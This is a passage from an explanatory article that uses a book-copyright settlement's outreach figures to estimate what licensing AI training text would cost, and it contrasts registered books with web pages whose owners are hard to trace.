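The administrator collected addresses from more than 170 publishers, writers' organisations, the US Copyright Office and commercial sources such as Amazon. It wrote to 594,945 possible owners and reached 506,194 of them, counting a letter or email as delivered if it was not returned. The owners it reached covered 99.5% of the works. By April 2026 owners had claimed 91.3% of the works, according to Martínez-Olguín's order.

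The administrator expected to spend about $15 million, or $31 a work, including advertising and claims processing. Finding a book's owner, writing to her and handling her reply would therefore cost about 1% of the $3,000 she was due. At the same rate, asking permission to use 500,000 books would cost less than $16 million.

A request to license a book would cost more than this, because the administrator did not have to negotiate terms and registered books are easier to trace than others, as the register names an owner. The 91.3% of owners who filed claims would not necessarily have agreed to training. They were claiming money for something Anthropic had already done, so they had nothing to lose by filling in the form.

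But the settlement does show that most owners of recent, registered books are not hard to find, and that most will answer a letter that offers enough money.

### Why web pages are different

Books were a small part of Meta's training data. About two-thirds of the data for Llama 1 and Llama 2 came from Common Crawl, the archive of web pages. If the same share applied to a set of 36 trillion tokens, 24 trillion would come from web pages, or 24 billion pages assuming 1,000 tokens per page.

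A developer gets 130,000 tokens from one agreement about a book. Getting as much text from web pages with different owners would take 130 agreements. Even at $1 a page, finding the owners and asking them would cost $24 billion before any fees, and for many pages the search would fail. A page may give no name or only a nickname, and the email address on it may have stopped working years ago. A forum discussion can have dozens of authors. Web pages have no register like the Copyright Office's register of books, and no publisher with a file of contracts.

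Paying every writer at the same rate would also be unaffordable. At $3,000 for every 130,000 tokens, all 36 trillion would cost about $830 billion. Few web pages would sell for that much, since many of their writers never expected to earn anything. But at a low rate, the payment for a page might be less than the cost of sending it.

A developer could make fewer requests by asking for whole websites at once, such as Reddit or a newspaper's archive. A few thousand such agreements might cover a useful part of the web, though the permission would come from the websites rather than from each person who wrote for them. A developer that waited for permission would still have to leave out most of the millions of small sites and abandoned blogs.
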